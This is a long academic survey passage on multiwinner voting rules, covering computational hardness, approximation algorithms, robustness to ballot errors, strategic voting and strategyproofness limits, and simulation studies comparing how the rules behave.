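On approval ballots, every Thiele rule is NP-hard except the one that simply counts approvals. Lassota and Sornat (2026) report in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules* that proportional approval voting and approval-based Chamberlin–Courant remain hard even if each voter approves exactly two candidates and each candidate has exactly three supporters. Their algorithm finds a winning committee under any Thiele rule in polynomial time if no candidate has more than two supporters.

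### Rules with few committees to check

Under the Perfectionist rule, a committee scores points only if it is exactly some voter's top k candidates. With 100 voters, there are at most 100 such committees to check.

A winning committee is also easy to find under the rule that adds the SNTV and Perfectionist scores. Faliszewski and colleagues find an SNTV winner and compare its total score with that of each voter's top k candidates. The same method, starting from a Bloc winner, works for the variant of Bloc that gives a bonus point when the committee is exactly a voter's top k.

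Their method also works for rules in which each committee member in a voter's top k adds the same amount to the score until the committee contains nearly all of that voter's top k. If the winning committee contains nearly all of some voter's top k, there are few enough possible committees to check each one, and if it doesn't, the Bloc rule finds it.

These results depend on each voter supporting exactly k candidates, their top k. If voters may approve any number of candidates, finding the winning committee under a rule with the Perfectionist weights (0, …, 0, 1) is NP-hard, and even approximating it is very difficult.

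### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

When the best committee is too hard to find, a good one may be enough. The greedy method repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the score the most. It guarantees at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score if the score has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. This means that adding a candidate to a committee raises the score at least as much as adding the same candidate after more members have joined.

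Chamberlin–Courant has this property because a new member helps a voter only by being better than the voter's current representative, and a larger committee has a representative at least as good. The same is true of any OWA-based rule whose weights never increase from one member to the next. For example, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 give the same score as adding

- half the points of the voter's best member,
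- a sixth of the total for the best two, and
- a third of the total for the best three.

Adding a member raises the total for the best t members only by as much as the new member beats the current t-th best. As the committee grows, the t-th best member becomes harder to beat.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let OPT be the highest possible score, and suppose the greedy committee so far scores g. If we add the members of an optimal committee to it one by one, the score ends at OPT or higher, so their gains total at least OPT − g. By diminishing returns, each would gain at least as much if added immediately. At least one of these k candidates would therefore gain (OPT − g)/k or more, and the greedy method chooses a candidate who gains at least that much. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after k steps

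greedy score ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT.

Greedy Chamberlin–Courant is guaranteed to reach at least 75 per cent of the optimal score for two seats and 65 per cent for ten. As the number of seats grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. In the twelve-voter election used earlier, the greedy method scored 39 out of a possible 40.

Top-k-counting rules have diminishing returns when their counting function is concave, meaning that each additional member adds no more than the one before. For approval ballots, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove in *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules* that a rule has diminishing returns only if the weights for a voter's first, second and later approved members never increase. If the second approved member added more than the first, adding both would raise the score by more than the sum of their separate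 gains.

Faliszewski and colleagues also state the 1 − 1/e guarantee for decomposable rules in which each place's points list gives at least as many points at every rank as the next place's list. The argument above does not establish this, because the two-threshold rule from the T-shirt shop meets their condition but does not have diminishing returns. If the shop displays one shirt that a customer finds good enough but not great, adding a great shirt sells no more shirts, but then adding a second great shirt sells one more.

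### How much is 63 per cent worth?

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for Borda points. With 100 candidates and ten seats, suppose some committee includes every voter's first choice, worth 99 points. The greedy committee could still average as little as 64.5 points per voter, which means a representative ranked about 35th on average.

A different argument gives a better guarantee. Suppose each step adds the candidate who is in the top 20 of the most voters still without a committee member in theirs. Each of these voters has 20 of the 100 candidates in their top 20, so some candidate must be in the top 20 of at least a fifth of them. After ten steps, at most 0.8¹⁰ of all voters, or 11 per cent, still have no member in their top 20. The rest have representatives worth at least 80 points, so the committee gets at least 72 per cent of the highest conceivable score.

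The Ranging algorithm tries every cut-off, not just 20, and keeps the best result. The score it guarantees approaches 100 per cent of the optimum as the number of seats grows, and when there are few seats, a computer can check every committee. Together, these methods can come as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time. Skowron and colleagues explain that Borda scores are easier to approximate because every voter gives high scores to many candidates, whereas a voter using an approval ballot may approve very few.

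For approval-based Chamberlin–Courant, guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e of the optimal score is NP-hard, as Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) note in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*. That result concerns the worst case, and Faliszewski and colleagues show that k-approval Chamberlin–Courant becomes easy to approximate when the number of candidates is small compared with k². Their example is Poland's 2015 parliamentary election, which had 460 seats and about 8,000 candidates. If each voter could name 460 acceptable candidates, which would be difficult in practice, each candidate added by the greedy algorithm would be acceptable to at least 5.75 per cent of the voters not yet represented. After 460 steps, fewer than one voter in 100 billion would be unrepresented, so the committee would represent everyone.

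### When each member adds more than the last

For rules with convex counting functions, the greedy guarantee generally fails. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that many of these rules are NP-hard, and that NearlyBloc, a rule close to Bloc, is probably hard even to approximate. Under NearlyBloc, a voter gives no points for the first committee member in their top k and one point for each additional one.

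An election built from a friendship network shows the difficulty. Each person is a candidate, and each friendship is a voter who ranks the two friends first, followed by dummy candidates who are in no other voter's top k. A committee of people then earns one point for each friendship between its members, so finding the best committee means finding a small group with as many friendships as possible.

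No fast algorithm is known that always gets within a constant factor of the densest such group, and there is evidence that none exists. A greedy method provides little guidance for the first choice, because the first person added always scores zero. Bloc would score each person by their number of friends and elect those with the most.

### Solving real elections exactly

NP-hardness describes how running time grows in the worst cases, and many elections of moderate size are solvable. The usual tool is integer programming, in which a solver maximises a sum subject to linear constraints and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, write out the standard program for approval ballots. For top-t proportional approval, let y_c be 1 if candidate c is on the committee and 0 if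 not. For each voter v and each j up to k, let x_{v,j} be 1 if v has at least j members in their top t. The solver then has to

maximise the sum of x_{v,j}/j over all v and j,

subject to two conditions:

- the y_c add up to k;
- for each voter v, the x_{v,j} add up to no more than the y_c of the candidates in v's top t.

The solver sets x_{v,1} to 1 before x_{v,2} because the first is worth more, not because a constraint requires it. With increasing weights, it would reverse the order and give a voter who had only one member the points for a tenth, so those rules need further constraints.

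If there are very few voters, many candidates are interchangeable. Under a top-k-counting rule, two candidates are equivalent if the same voters rank them in their top k. With five voters, there are at most 31 types of candidate who are in anyone's top k, however many candidates there are, so the program only has to decide how many of each type to elect. This works for concave counting functions, but the number of types roughly doubles with each extra voter.

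The winning committee is also easier to find when the committee is small, since there are only 161,700 ways to choose three of 100 candidates. But the number of possible committees grows roughly as m^k, where m is the number of candidates and k is the committee size, and theorists do not expect an algorithm that avoids this kind of growth for Thiele rules in general.

### Candidates or voters on a line

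The winning committee under Chamberlin–Courant is much easier to find if the candidates lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. Suppose we choose the members from left to right and the latest is c. A voter who prefers an earlier member to c also prefers c to anyone further right, so adding another member on the right doesn't change that voter's favorite member. How much the next member adds to the committee's score therefore depends only on c and the new member.

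A computer can calculate this gain once for each pair of candidates, then find the best committee of each size ending at each candidate. For ten seats and 100 candidates, the second step takes fewer than 50,000 comparisons. Sornat and colleagues reduced the total running time from about nm² to little more than nm, almost the time needed to read the ballots.

Their algorithm also helps when a few candidates don't fit on the line, such as new politicians whom voters place differently. One can try every combination of these candidates as winners and fill the remaining seats from the others, which takes 1,024 attempts for ten such candidates. The problem is harder with more complicated patterns. When candidates lie on a branching tree, Chamberlin–Courant is NP-hard even with Borda points.

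Fast algorithms also exist for single-crossing preferences, where the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other.

Winning committees under Thiele rules are easy to find if each voter approves a block of neighbouring candidates on a line. The top t candidates in a single-peaked ranking always form such a block, so the same is true of top-t proportional approval when preferences are single-peaked.

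Suppose the voters can be put in order, perhaps by age, so that each candidate has the support of a consecutive block of them. In 2026, Manurangsi and Sornat gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a winning committee in this case for every Thiele rule, which settled a question that had been open for ten years. The algorithm replaces the fixed committee size with a penalty for each member. An ordinary linear solver can handle the resulting problem because, even when fractions are allowed, there is always an optimal solution in whole numbers.

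A higher penalty per member produces a smaller committee, so the algorithm searches for the penalty that gives k members. Sometimes the size skips k, and the algorithm then combines a committee that is too small with one that is too large. This step uses a theorem that each additional seat raises the best possible score by no more than the previous one did.

To prove this, they treat each candidate as a block of voters and pool the blocks from two committees. They sort the starting points and end points separately, pair them in order to form new blocks, and deal these alternately into two groups. This splits each voter's blocks as evenly as possible, which maximises total satisfaction because each additional member adds no more than the one before. A series of swaps then turns the new blocks back into real candidates without reducing the number of members any voter approves. Google's AI model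 Gemini Deep Think produced the central proof in its first response, and Manurangsi and Sornat then generalised it.

### Small committees and one extra seat

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues gave two algorithms for elections where voters' approvals overlap little, meaning that no d voters all approve the same d candidates. When d and the committee size k are small, the first finds a committee whose score is within any chosen percentage of the best. The second finds a committee of k + 1 members that scores as much as the best committee of k. A city that can build one extra fire station could therefore match the score of the best plan without finding that plan.

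The proven running times are still enormous for ten seats, and the condition on overlap is unlikely to hold where parties are strong. For example, if 20 party supporters approve the same 20 candidates, d must be at least 21.

### Heuristics in practice

*Effective Heuristics for Committee Scoring Rules* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2018) compares four general methods with exact results from an integer programming solver, using elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. The table gives the times for choosing ten members on an office computer.

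| Method | How it chooses a committee | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | adds the candidate with the largest immediate gain | 0.5 s |
| Simulated annealing | starts with a random committee and tries 2,000 random replacements, occasionally accepting a worse committee | 1 s |
| Removal | starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one who contributes least | 10 s |
| Banzhaf | adds the candidate with the largest average gain if the other seats are filled at random | 24 s |

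The first experiment used rules that score a committee by adding up the Borda points of each voter's t highest-ranked members, with t from 1 to 10. For each t, it included 5,000 elections with random rankings and 5,000 in which voters and candidates were points in a square and voters ranked candidates by distance. The comparison used members' ranks instead of Borda points, because adding 100 candidates at the bottom of every ballot would raise every committee's points without making any committee better.

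Greedy did worst. For t = 3 in the square, its members' ranks were on average 18 per cent higher (worse) than the optimum. Removal and Banzhaf were never more than 10 per cent above the optimum, and simulated annealing did very well throughout.

The second experiment tested Chamberlin–Courant with 2 to 30 seats. Greedy was the worst method up to about 20 seats. Above that, Ranging was the worst, although it has the strongest theoretical guarantee. Removal did very well at every size, but only with the right scoring in the early rounds. If it counted only each voter's best remaining candidate from the start, its average error for ten seats in the square rose from 3 to 10 per cent. With 100 candidates left, nearly every voter still has their favourite, so removing any one of most candidates appears to make little or no difference to the score. Faliszewski and colleagues instead counted each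 voter's ten best candidates when 100 remained, and fewer as the field shrank.

Finding a committee with a good score may not be enough if the candidates are people who want to win. If a funding agency uses simulated annealing, researchers whose proposals it rejects could question whether the algorithm's random choices were really random. The agency might therefore prefer removal or Banzhaf, which make no random choices except possibly to break ties. An online shop choosing products for its home page doesn't have this problem.

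## How much can a changed or dishonest ballot alter the committee?

Someone who ranks thirty candidates can easily put two adjacent ones in the wrong order. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* defines a rule's robustness level as the largest number of committee members who can lose their seats when one voter swaps two adjacent candidates. For typical rules, the level is either 1 or k, where k is the size of the committee.

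### One swap on one ballot

The level is 1 for SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda, and for k-Copeland, which elects the k candidates who win the most head-to-head majority contests. All four rules score each candidate separately, so moving x up past y on a ballot can only raise x's score and lower y's. At most one seat therefore changes hands, with x replacing y or another candidate, or another candidate replacing y.

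The level is k for Chamberlin–Courant, for STV, and for rules that always elect a weakly stable committee when one exists. For example, under Chamberlin–Courant, suppose eight voters rank four candidates for two seats. Each voter puts one of a and b and one of c and d in the top two places, and each of the eight possible orderings of the top two occurs once. The committees {a, b} and {c, d} tie with 20 points, and every other pair has 18. A ninth voter with the ranking a, c, b, d puts {a, b} ahead by 23 to 22. If this voter accidentally swaps a and c, {c, d} wins by 23 to 22.

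Under STV, one swap can change who drops out first. Suppose 23 voters fill two seats, so the quota is 8. Candidates w, y and z have six first places each and x has five, so x drops out. Two of x's ballots pass to y and three to w, and both reach the quota. If one of y's supporters had put x first and y second, y would have dropped out instead. If two of y's five remaining ballots had then passed to x and three to z, x and z would have won instead of w and y.

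For the stable rules, suppose there are two groups of three candidates, with a majority cycle within each group and a tie between any two candidates from different groups. With three seats, only the two complete groups are weakly stable, because any mixed committee leaves out somebody who beats one of its members. If a single swap turns one of the ties into a defeat for a member of one group, the other group becomes the only weakly stable committee.

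When one mistaken swap replaces the whole committee, the voters lose little compared with the candidates who lose their seats. One swap changes any committee's Chamberlin–Courant score by at most one point, so a committee that wins because of the mistake was at most two points behind the best one on the correct ballots.

*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) finds the same division on approval ballots. Depending on the rule, adding, removing or moving a single approval can replace either one committee member or all k.

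### How many swaps it takes

The robustness level is the most that one swap can change the committee. The robustness radius of a particular election is the smallest number of swaps that changes its result. The radius varies a good deal between rules in the twelve-voter election used throughout, where five voters rank the candidates a, c, d, e, b, four rank them b, c, d, e, a, and three rank them d, e, c, b, a.

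| Rule | Committee | Fewest swaps | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | a, b | 1 | a supporter of b puts c first, so b and d tie |
| Bloc | a, c | 2 | a supporter of a moves a down to third, so a, b and d tie |
| k-Borda | c, d | 6 | six voters swap d and e, who then tie |
| Chamberlin–Courant | a, d | 1 | a supporter of a puts c first, so {c, d} wins by 40 to 39 |

The radius is easy to compute for k-Borda, since we only need to compare each committee member with each candidate left out. Elkind and coauthors had already shown that it is easy to compute for every single-winner scoring rule. For multiwinner rules the problem is typically NP-hard, but some algorithms work well when part of the input, such as the number of candidates, is small.

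Accidental errors do not usually fall where they would most affect the result, so *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* also includes an experiment with random swaps, using 10 candidates, 50 voters and three seats. Over 200 runs, k-Borda withstood more swaps on average than the other rules tested. This is another reason to use k-Borda for a shortlist when the judges are careless or unsure, but the experiment did not cover judges who misrank candidates on purpose.

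### What counts as a gain

A voter's ranking of candidates does not settle which of two committees is better for that voter when neither committee's positions in the ranking dominate the other's. In *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, Austin Lieberman and Matthew Jones therefore use two standards to judge whether a dishonest ballot helps the voter. The first compares the voter's highest-ranked member of each committee, then the second-highest if those are the same, and so on. The second adds up the members' Borda points. If a voter ranks six candidates from a to f, {a, f} is better than {b, d} by the first standard but worse by the second, with 5 points against 6. In every example they give of a voter gaining from a dishonest ballot, the voter gains by both standards.

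### Burying a rival

Burying means ranking a candidate lower than one honestly would, to help somebody else. One of Lieberman and Jones's examples has four voters choosing two of five candidates under k-Borda:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e.
- Voter 2: a, c, e, d, b.
- Voter 3: b, a, c, d, e.
- Voter 4: c, b, e, a, d.

The scores are 12 for a, 11 for c, 10 for b, 4 for e and 3 for d, so the shortlist is {a, c}. Voter 1 prefers b to c and submits a, b, e, d, c instead. Candidate c drops to 9 points, and the shortlist becomes {a, b}.

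Voter 4 can retaliate with the ballot c, e, a, d, b, which cuts b's score to 7 and restores {a, c}. But e now also has 7 points, although nobody honestly ranks e above third. If enough voters bury their rivals, a candidate whom nobody much wants can end up on the shortlist.

Burying also works under Chamberlin–Courant, where the voter has to weaken a rival committee. In another of their examples, with 32 voters, {c, f} beats {a, b} by 138 points to 137. One voter ranks a first, b second and c third. If this voter moves c down to fifth place, {c, f} loses two points, because c represents the voter on that committee. The score of {a, b} doesn't change, because a represents the voter there, so {a, b} wins by 137 points to 136.

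### Voting as a group

*On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2018) studies groups of voters who coordinate their ballots. In its main example, a jury of seven chooses two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony, and each member votes for two. Three junior members vote for the music from *Final Fantasy* and *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Two senior members vote for two pieces by Mozart, and the other two vote for two by Beethoven. The juniors' choices win with three votes each, while the other pieces get two each. If all four seniors instead vote for the same Mozart piece and the same Beethoven piece, those two win with four votes each.

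This example uses Bloc with two seats. Under SNTV, if the juniors all voted for the same piece, the seniors could win only one place, because they have four votes and would need eight to give two pieces four each.

In the general model, the coalition knows how everyone else will vote. Each member gives each candidate a numerical value and values a shortlist at the sum of its candidates' values. Suppose one member values two candidates at 10 and 4, and another values them at 1 and 5. Bredereck and colleagues consider three ways to combine the members' values into a measure of what the coalition gets from a shortlist of these two candidates.

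| Measure | How it works | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | adds up everyone's values | 14 + 6 = 20 |
| Egalitarian | takes the total of the least satisfied member | 6 |
| Candidate-wise egalitarian | takes the lowest value any member gives each candidate, then adds these up | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The last measure suits financial experts who are choosing investments together and want to count only the benefit that the most pessimistic of them expects.

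A plan that is best by the utilitarian measure can leave a member of the coalition worse off than honest voting would. In one SNTV example with two manipulators, honest voting gives the first a value of 0 and the second 7. If both vote for the first one's favourite, the total rises to 11, but the second one's value drops to 1. The plan makes sense if the first can compensate the second, perhaps with money or a favour. The model does not cover whether members would stay in the coalition.

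Bredereck and colleagues analyse rules under which each voter gives one point to each of ℓ candidates, which include SNTV and Bloc. Under the utilitarian and candidate-wise measures, a coalition can work out its best way to vote in polynomial time. These measures give each candidate a single value for the whole coalition, so the task is to elect the most valuable candidates the coalition has enough votes for. This is especially easy under Bloc, because all the manipulators can cast the same ballot, naming the k candidates they want. For other values of ℓ, they may have to divide their votes or place spare votes where they do no harm.

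The problem is NP-hard under the egalitarian measure, even for SNTV and regardless of how the organisers break ties. If each manipulator wants at least one acceptable candidate on the list, finding k candidates that satisfy them all is a covering problem like the one that makes k-approval Chamberlin–Courant hard.

This computational hardness gives a real shortlist little protection against manipulation. The egalitarian problem is tractable when the coalition is small and its members assign candidates only a few different values, such as "suitable" and "unsuitable", as in most attempts to manipulate a hiring department's shortlist. Manipulators are probably hindered more by not knowing the other ballots. The results also do not cover k-Borda.

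### Ballots that stop early

When voters rank only some of the candidates, the organisers have to decide how many points the rest receive. If a voter lists only a and b out of five candidates, a gets 4 Borda points and b gets 3. Lieberman and Jones call a rule pessimistic if it gives the other three nothing, and optimistic if it gives each of them 2, as though each were ranked third.

Under the pessimistic version, a voter can gain by ranking fewer candidates. Suppose the five ballots in a two-seat k-Borda election are a, b, c; a, b, c; b, d; c, b, e; and c, a. Candidate b has 13 points, c has 12 and a has 11, so b and c win. If the first voter leaves c off, c drops to 10 and a takes its seat. Under the optimistic version, c would get 2 points from this voter whether or not the voter ranked it.

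The optimistic version rewards voters for ranking candidates they have no opinion about. A voter who lists only a and b gives 2 points to each other candidate, including a's closest rival. The voter can take those 2 points away from the rival by completing the ballot and ranking the rival last.

Lieberman and Jones turn these and other strategies into six axioms:

- Append later-no-harm: adding candidates to the end of a ballot never costs a candidate already on it a seat.
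- Append later-no-help: adding candidates to the end never wins a seat for a candidate already on it.
- Reorder later-no-harm and reorder later-no-help: the same two conditions, but for rearranging the candidates below the one in question.
- No skipped payment: a voter who contributes to a candidate also contributes to every winner they rank higher.
- Favourite betrayal: no voter can get a better committee by exchanging their favourite with another candidate on the ballot.

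The nine rules tested are Bloc, STV, Meek STV, and the optimistic and pessimistic versions of k-Borda, Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe's rule. Meek STV is a version of STV in which winners keep receiving transferred votes and pass on whatever they don't need.

| Rule | Append: no harm | Append: no help | Reorder: no harm | Reorder: no help | No skipped payment | Favourite betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
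| STV | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Meek STV | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bloc | no* | yes | no* | no* | yes | no* |
| k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, pessimistic | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, optimistic | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Monroe, both versions | no | no | no | no | no | no |

\* Only by creating or breaking a tie.

Both forms of STV satisfy the first four axioms because a ballot moves on to a lower choice only after the higher one has won or been eliminated. SNTV, which is not among the nine rules, also satisfies them because it counts only first choices.

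STV fails the fifth axiom because a voter can avoid using part of their vote on a candidate who will win anyway. Suppose eight voters fill two seats, so the quota is 3. One ranks a, b, d and another ranks a, b. Three list only a, one lists only b, and two list only c. Candidate a wins with five votes, two more than needed. The first two ballots each pass 0.4 of a vote to b, who then has 1.8, fewer than c's 2, so {a, c} wins. If the first voter instead ranks d, a, b, candidate a still wins. Then d drops out, and the whole ballot skips a and goes to b, who beats c by 2.25 to 2. Under Meek STV, a would have kept a share of that ballot.

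Monroe's rule fails for a similar reason. Suppose four voters rank the candidates abcd, adcb, acdb and cbda. With two seats, {a, c} beats {a, b} by 11 points to 10. Three voters rank a first, but a can represent only two of them, so in {a, b} the first voter is represented by b. If this voter moves b to the top, {a, b} rises to 11 points, {a, c} falls to 10, and b is elected instead of c. This is also a case of favourite betrayal, because the voter gains by ranking b above their true favourite, a.

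A "no" in the table means the strategy works in at least one election. The paper uses proofs and constructed examples, not data from real elections, so it does not show how often a strategy would succeed or backfire. Lieberman and Jones consider append later-no-harm especially important when well-informed critics choose finalists for an award, because ranking many candidates should not hurt those critics' favourites. They give more weight to append later-no-help when voters don't know all the candidates. For k-Borda, this favours the optimistic version for the critics and the pessimistic version for the less informed voters. If everyone ranks every candidate, the two versions are identical and burying works under both.

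### Limits on strategyproof rules

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can do better by voting dishonestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, states that under any strategyproof rule, one voter dictates the result. It holds if the rule always returns a single outcome, at least three outcomes can win, and voters may rank the outcomes in any order. The theorem applies to committees if each committee counts as an outcome.

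*Strategy-proof resolute social choice correspondences* (Oezyurt and Sanver, 2008) shows that, for committees of a fixed size, an impossibility of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite kind still holds under any restriction that reasonably relates voters' preferences over committees to their preferences over members. For example, someone who prefers a to b will normally prefer {a, c} to {b, c}, but assuming this does not avoid the impossibility.

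Approval ballots allow more. If voters only care how many of the candidates they approve are elected, electing the k candidates with the most approvals is strategyproof, provided a suitable fixed order breaks ties. That rule can give a majority every seat, however. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves that adding even a weak form of proportionality makes strategyproofness impossible. The theorem requires at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that k divides exactly. Under these conditions, no approval rule that elects a single committee has all three of the following properties:

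- Weak efficiency: a candidate whom nobody approves can win only if fewer than k candidates have any approvals.
- Proportionality: when voters divide into parties with no candidates in common, a candidate who is the only choice of at least n/k voters wins a seat.
- Strategyproofness: no voter can add to their approved winners, without losing any, by submitting a dishonest ballot.

Peters found the proof with the help of a computer and then simplified it by hand. The condition on the number of voters seems to matter, because the computer search found rules with all three properties in some cases where k does not divide n. With stronger proportionality axioms, the impossibility holds for every large enough electorate.

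Manipulation by groups is even harder to prevent. Call a rule unanimous if it elects k candidates whenever all voters approve exactly those k. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) shows that if at least two candidates must lose, no unanimous approval rule can prevent every group from misreporting so that one member gains and none loses. Even a dictatorship fails this group condition, because a dictator who approves fewer than k candidates doesn't care who fills the remaining seats and can change the ballot to help another voter without losing anything.

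## What do the rules choose in simulated and real elections?

Proofs and constructed examples show what a rule can do in at least one election. Researchers find out what it usually does by running it on thousands of simulated elections or on ballots from real ones.

### Voters and candidates in a plane

Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, placed voters and candidates at random points in a plane and had each voter rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The two coordinates could stand for opinions on two issues, such as taxation and immigration. Each election had 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats. Voters and candidates came from the same distribution, which was a square, a disc, one bell-shaped cluster or four smaller clusters. For each rule and distribution, the experiment ran 10,000 elections and mapped where the winners fell.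 (It first appeared in 2017, in a version that mistakenly presented the HarmonicBorda results as those of top-k proportional approval.)

A map of 10,000 elections can look balanced even if every committee is lopsided. Elkind and colleagues therefore also counted the winners in each quarter of the plane and averaged the variance of the four counts. If variance is the average squared difference from five, the even share for a committee of 20, then a committee split 6, 6, 4 and 4 has a variance of 1, and one split 11, 6, 3 and 0 has a variance of 16.5. Committees drawn at random would average 3.75.

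| Rule | Where the winners fall | Variance, square | Variance, one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | spread out, with bands near the edges | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | almost the same as Monroe | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| STV | in proportion to the voters | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| HarmonicBorda (q = 1) | evenly over the central area, none at the extremes | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| SNTV | in proportion to the voters, but only on average | 3.29 | 3.28 |
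| k-Borda | close together at the centre | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| Bloc | near edges and corners, or in a ring around the centre | 17.79 | 18.71 |

k-Borda did what theory predicts for a shortlisting rule, choosing similar candidates with broad support. Its variance is high only because a tight group at the centre can easily fall mostly on one side of a dividing line.

SNTV's map matches the distribution of voters best, but its individual committees are hardly more balanced than random ones. It elects candidates from places that happen to have many voters and few candidates, and these accidents average out over 10,000 elections. The same averaging may help explain why SNTV did well in the party simulations of Boratyn and Stolicki, who added up the seats from many districts.

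Surprisingly, STV's committees matched the voters both on average and when each committee was considered separately. Elkind and colleagues call STV exceptionally good for electing parliaments, although some of them had found it unappealing until recently.

Bloc did worst. With a single cluster, it elected fewer candidates from the centre than from a ring around it. The centre has the most voters but also the most candidates, who take points from one another. Bloc's committees were also lopsided, probably because neighbouring candidates share most of their supporters and tend to win together.

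Chamberlin–Courant produced varied committees, as expected, but with a bias that Elkind and colleagues had not foreseen. Candidates near the edge of the square or disc win more often because they have fewer close rivals. Once one of them is on the committee, its neighbours add little, so candidates slightly further in win less often. With ten seats on the disc, the map shows two clear rings.

Monroe's rule gave nearly the same maps because Chamberlin–Courant already divided the voters fairly evenly. About 80 per cent of the members Chamberlin–Courant elected represented between 7 and 13 voters, and Monroe's rule requires each member to represent exactly ten. The two rules gave different results when candidates and voters occupied different squares that only partly overlapped. Many voters then had no candidate near them, and their closest candidates were at one corner of the overlap. Monroe's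 rule and STV elected more members from around that corner, while Chamberlin–Courant spread its members over the whole overlap.

The experiment also showed a weakness in Greedy Chamberlin–Courant. It always starts with the Borda winner, so its map has a spike at the centre surrounded by a gap. The Ranging algorithm, which tries many cut-offs, came closest to the exact rule. Elkind and colleagues say they cannot explain why it did so much better than the individual cut-offs it tries.

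These results depend on the model. Representing preferences as distances in a plane suits political opinions better than films, since somebody may love both westerns and musicals and dislike everything in between. The numbers of voters and candidates also cause some odd effects. With 200 of each, a candidate gets one first-place vote on average, so a single ballot can decide an SNTV seat. In the experiment with 30 seats, STV's quota was seven, so the first 28 winners used up 196 voters. The other four voters chose the 29th member, and the 30th was chosen at random.

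### How often the rules break axioms

*What Voting Rules Actually Do*, which Joshua Caiata, Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson released in August 2025, measures how often rules violate axioms. It uses 16 models of how voters form rankings, ranging from completely random ballots to identical ones and including two kinds of single-peaked preferences and eight spatial models with three or ten dimensions. Each election has 50 voters and five, six or seven candidates. The study covers every committee size and generates 25,000 elections for each combination.

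The violation rate of an axiom is the share of elections in which the chosen committee violates it. The table gives rates for elections with seven candidates, averaged over all models and committee sizes. The mean covers 13 axioms. Dummett's condition is PSC applied only to coalitions that share exactly as many top candidates as the seats they can claim.

| Rule | Mean of 13 axioms | Fixed majority | Gehrlein stability | Dummett's condition |
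|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 2.1% | 1.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Bloc | 3.9% | 0 | 25.4% | 8.0% |
| Top-k proportional approval | 4.3% | 0.4% | 30.8% | 8.8% |
| STV | 4.8% | 2.9% | 44.2% | 0 |
| SNTV | 9.9% | 10.6% | 61.9% | 6.2% |
| k-approval Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% | 14.1% | 75.6% | 30.8% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 16.0% | 84.5% | 32.6% |

The fixed-majority criterion requires that if a majority of voters rank the same k candidates on top, those candidates win all k seats. A table of proofs shows that k-Borda, top-k proportional approval and SNTV all fail it, but in these elections their violation rates are 1.1, 0.4 and 10.6 per cent respectively. Every rule in the table also fails Gehrlein stability, which requires each committee member to beat each excluded candidate head-to-head, but SNTV violates it five times as often as k-Borda.

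A low violation rate may also mean that the axiom seldom applies. A procedure that the study designed to break as many axioms as possible violates the fixed-majority criterion in only 17.5 per cent of elections, presumably because few of the other elections had a united majority to overrule. If so, k-Borda overruled about one united majority in sixteen, and SNTV about three in five. Nearly half of SNTV's failures were in elections where all voters agreed on the top k. When all ballots are identical, SNTV leaves every seat but one to the tie-break.

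Rules that select individually popular candidates also did well on proportionality. For example, k-Borda broke Dummett's condition less often than SNTV or top-k proportional approval did. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson's *What Voting Rules Actually Do* suggests that committees of individually popular candidates often represent voters well. That may hold for these elections, but half of the 16 models are spatial, and the results could be very different in elections with two hostile parties.

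The mean is a poor guide to choosing a rule. It gives all 13 axioms equal weight, though some follow from others. It also leaves out every axiom that compares two elections, such as committee monotonicity, candidate monotonicity and consistency. A department drawing up a shortlist would probably care more about committee monotonicity than about several of the axioms in the mean.

### Which rules choose alike

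The study measures the distance between two committees by counting the members of one who are not in the other and dividing by the largest possible count. With seven candidates and three seats, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are a third apart. Two committees drawn at random from seven candidates are 0.71 apart, averaged over all committee sizes.

Bloc and top-k proportional approval are 0.07 apart, so the harmonic weights rarely change the result in elections this small. k-Borda is about 0.25 from both. STV is 0.30 from SNTV and 0.32 from k-Borda. The k-approval version of Chamberlin–Courant is 0.12 from Monroe's rule but 0.60 from k-Borda. It is 0.67 from its greedy version, almost as far as it is from a random committee.

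Tie-breaking accounts for much of this last group of figures. With seven candidates and four or more seats, every committee includes someone from every voter's top k, because any two sets of four candidates out of seven must overlap. All committees then tie under k-approval Chamberlin–Courant, and the winner depends only on a fixed order of names. This happens for three of the six committee sizes.

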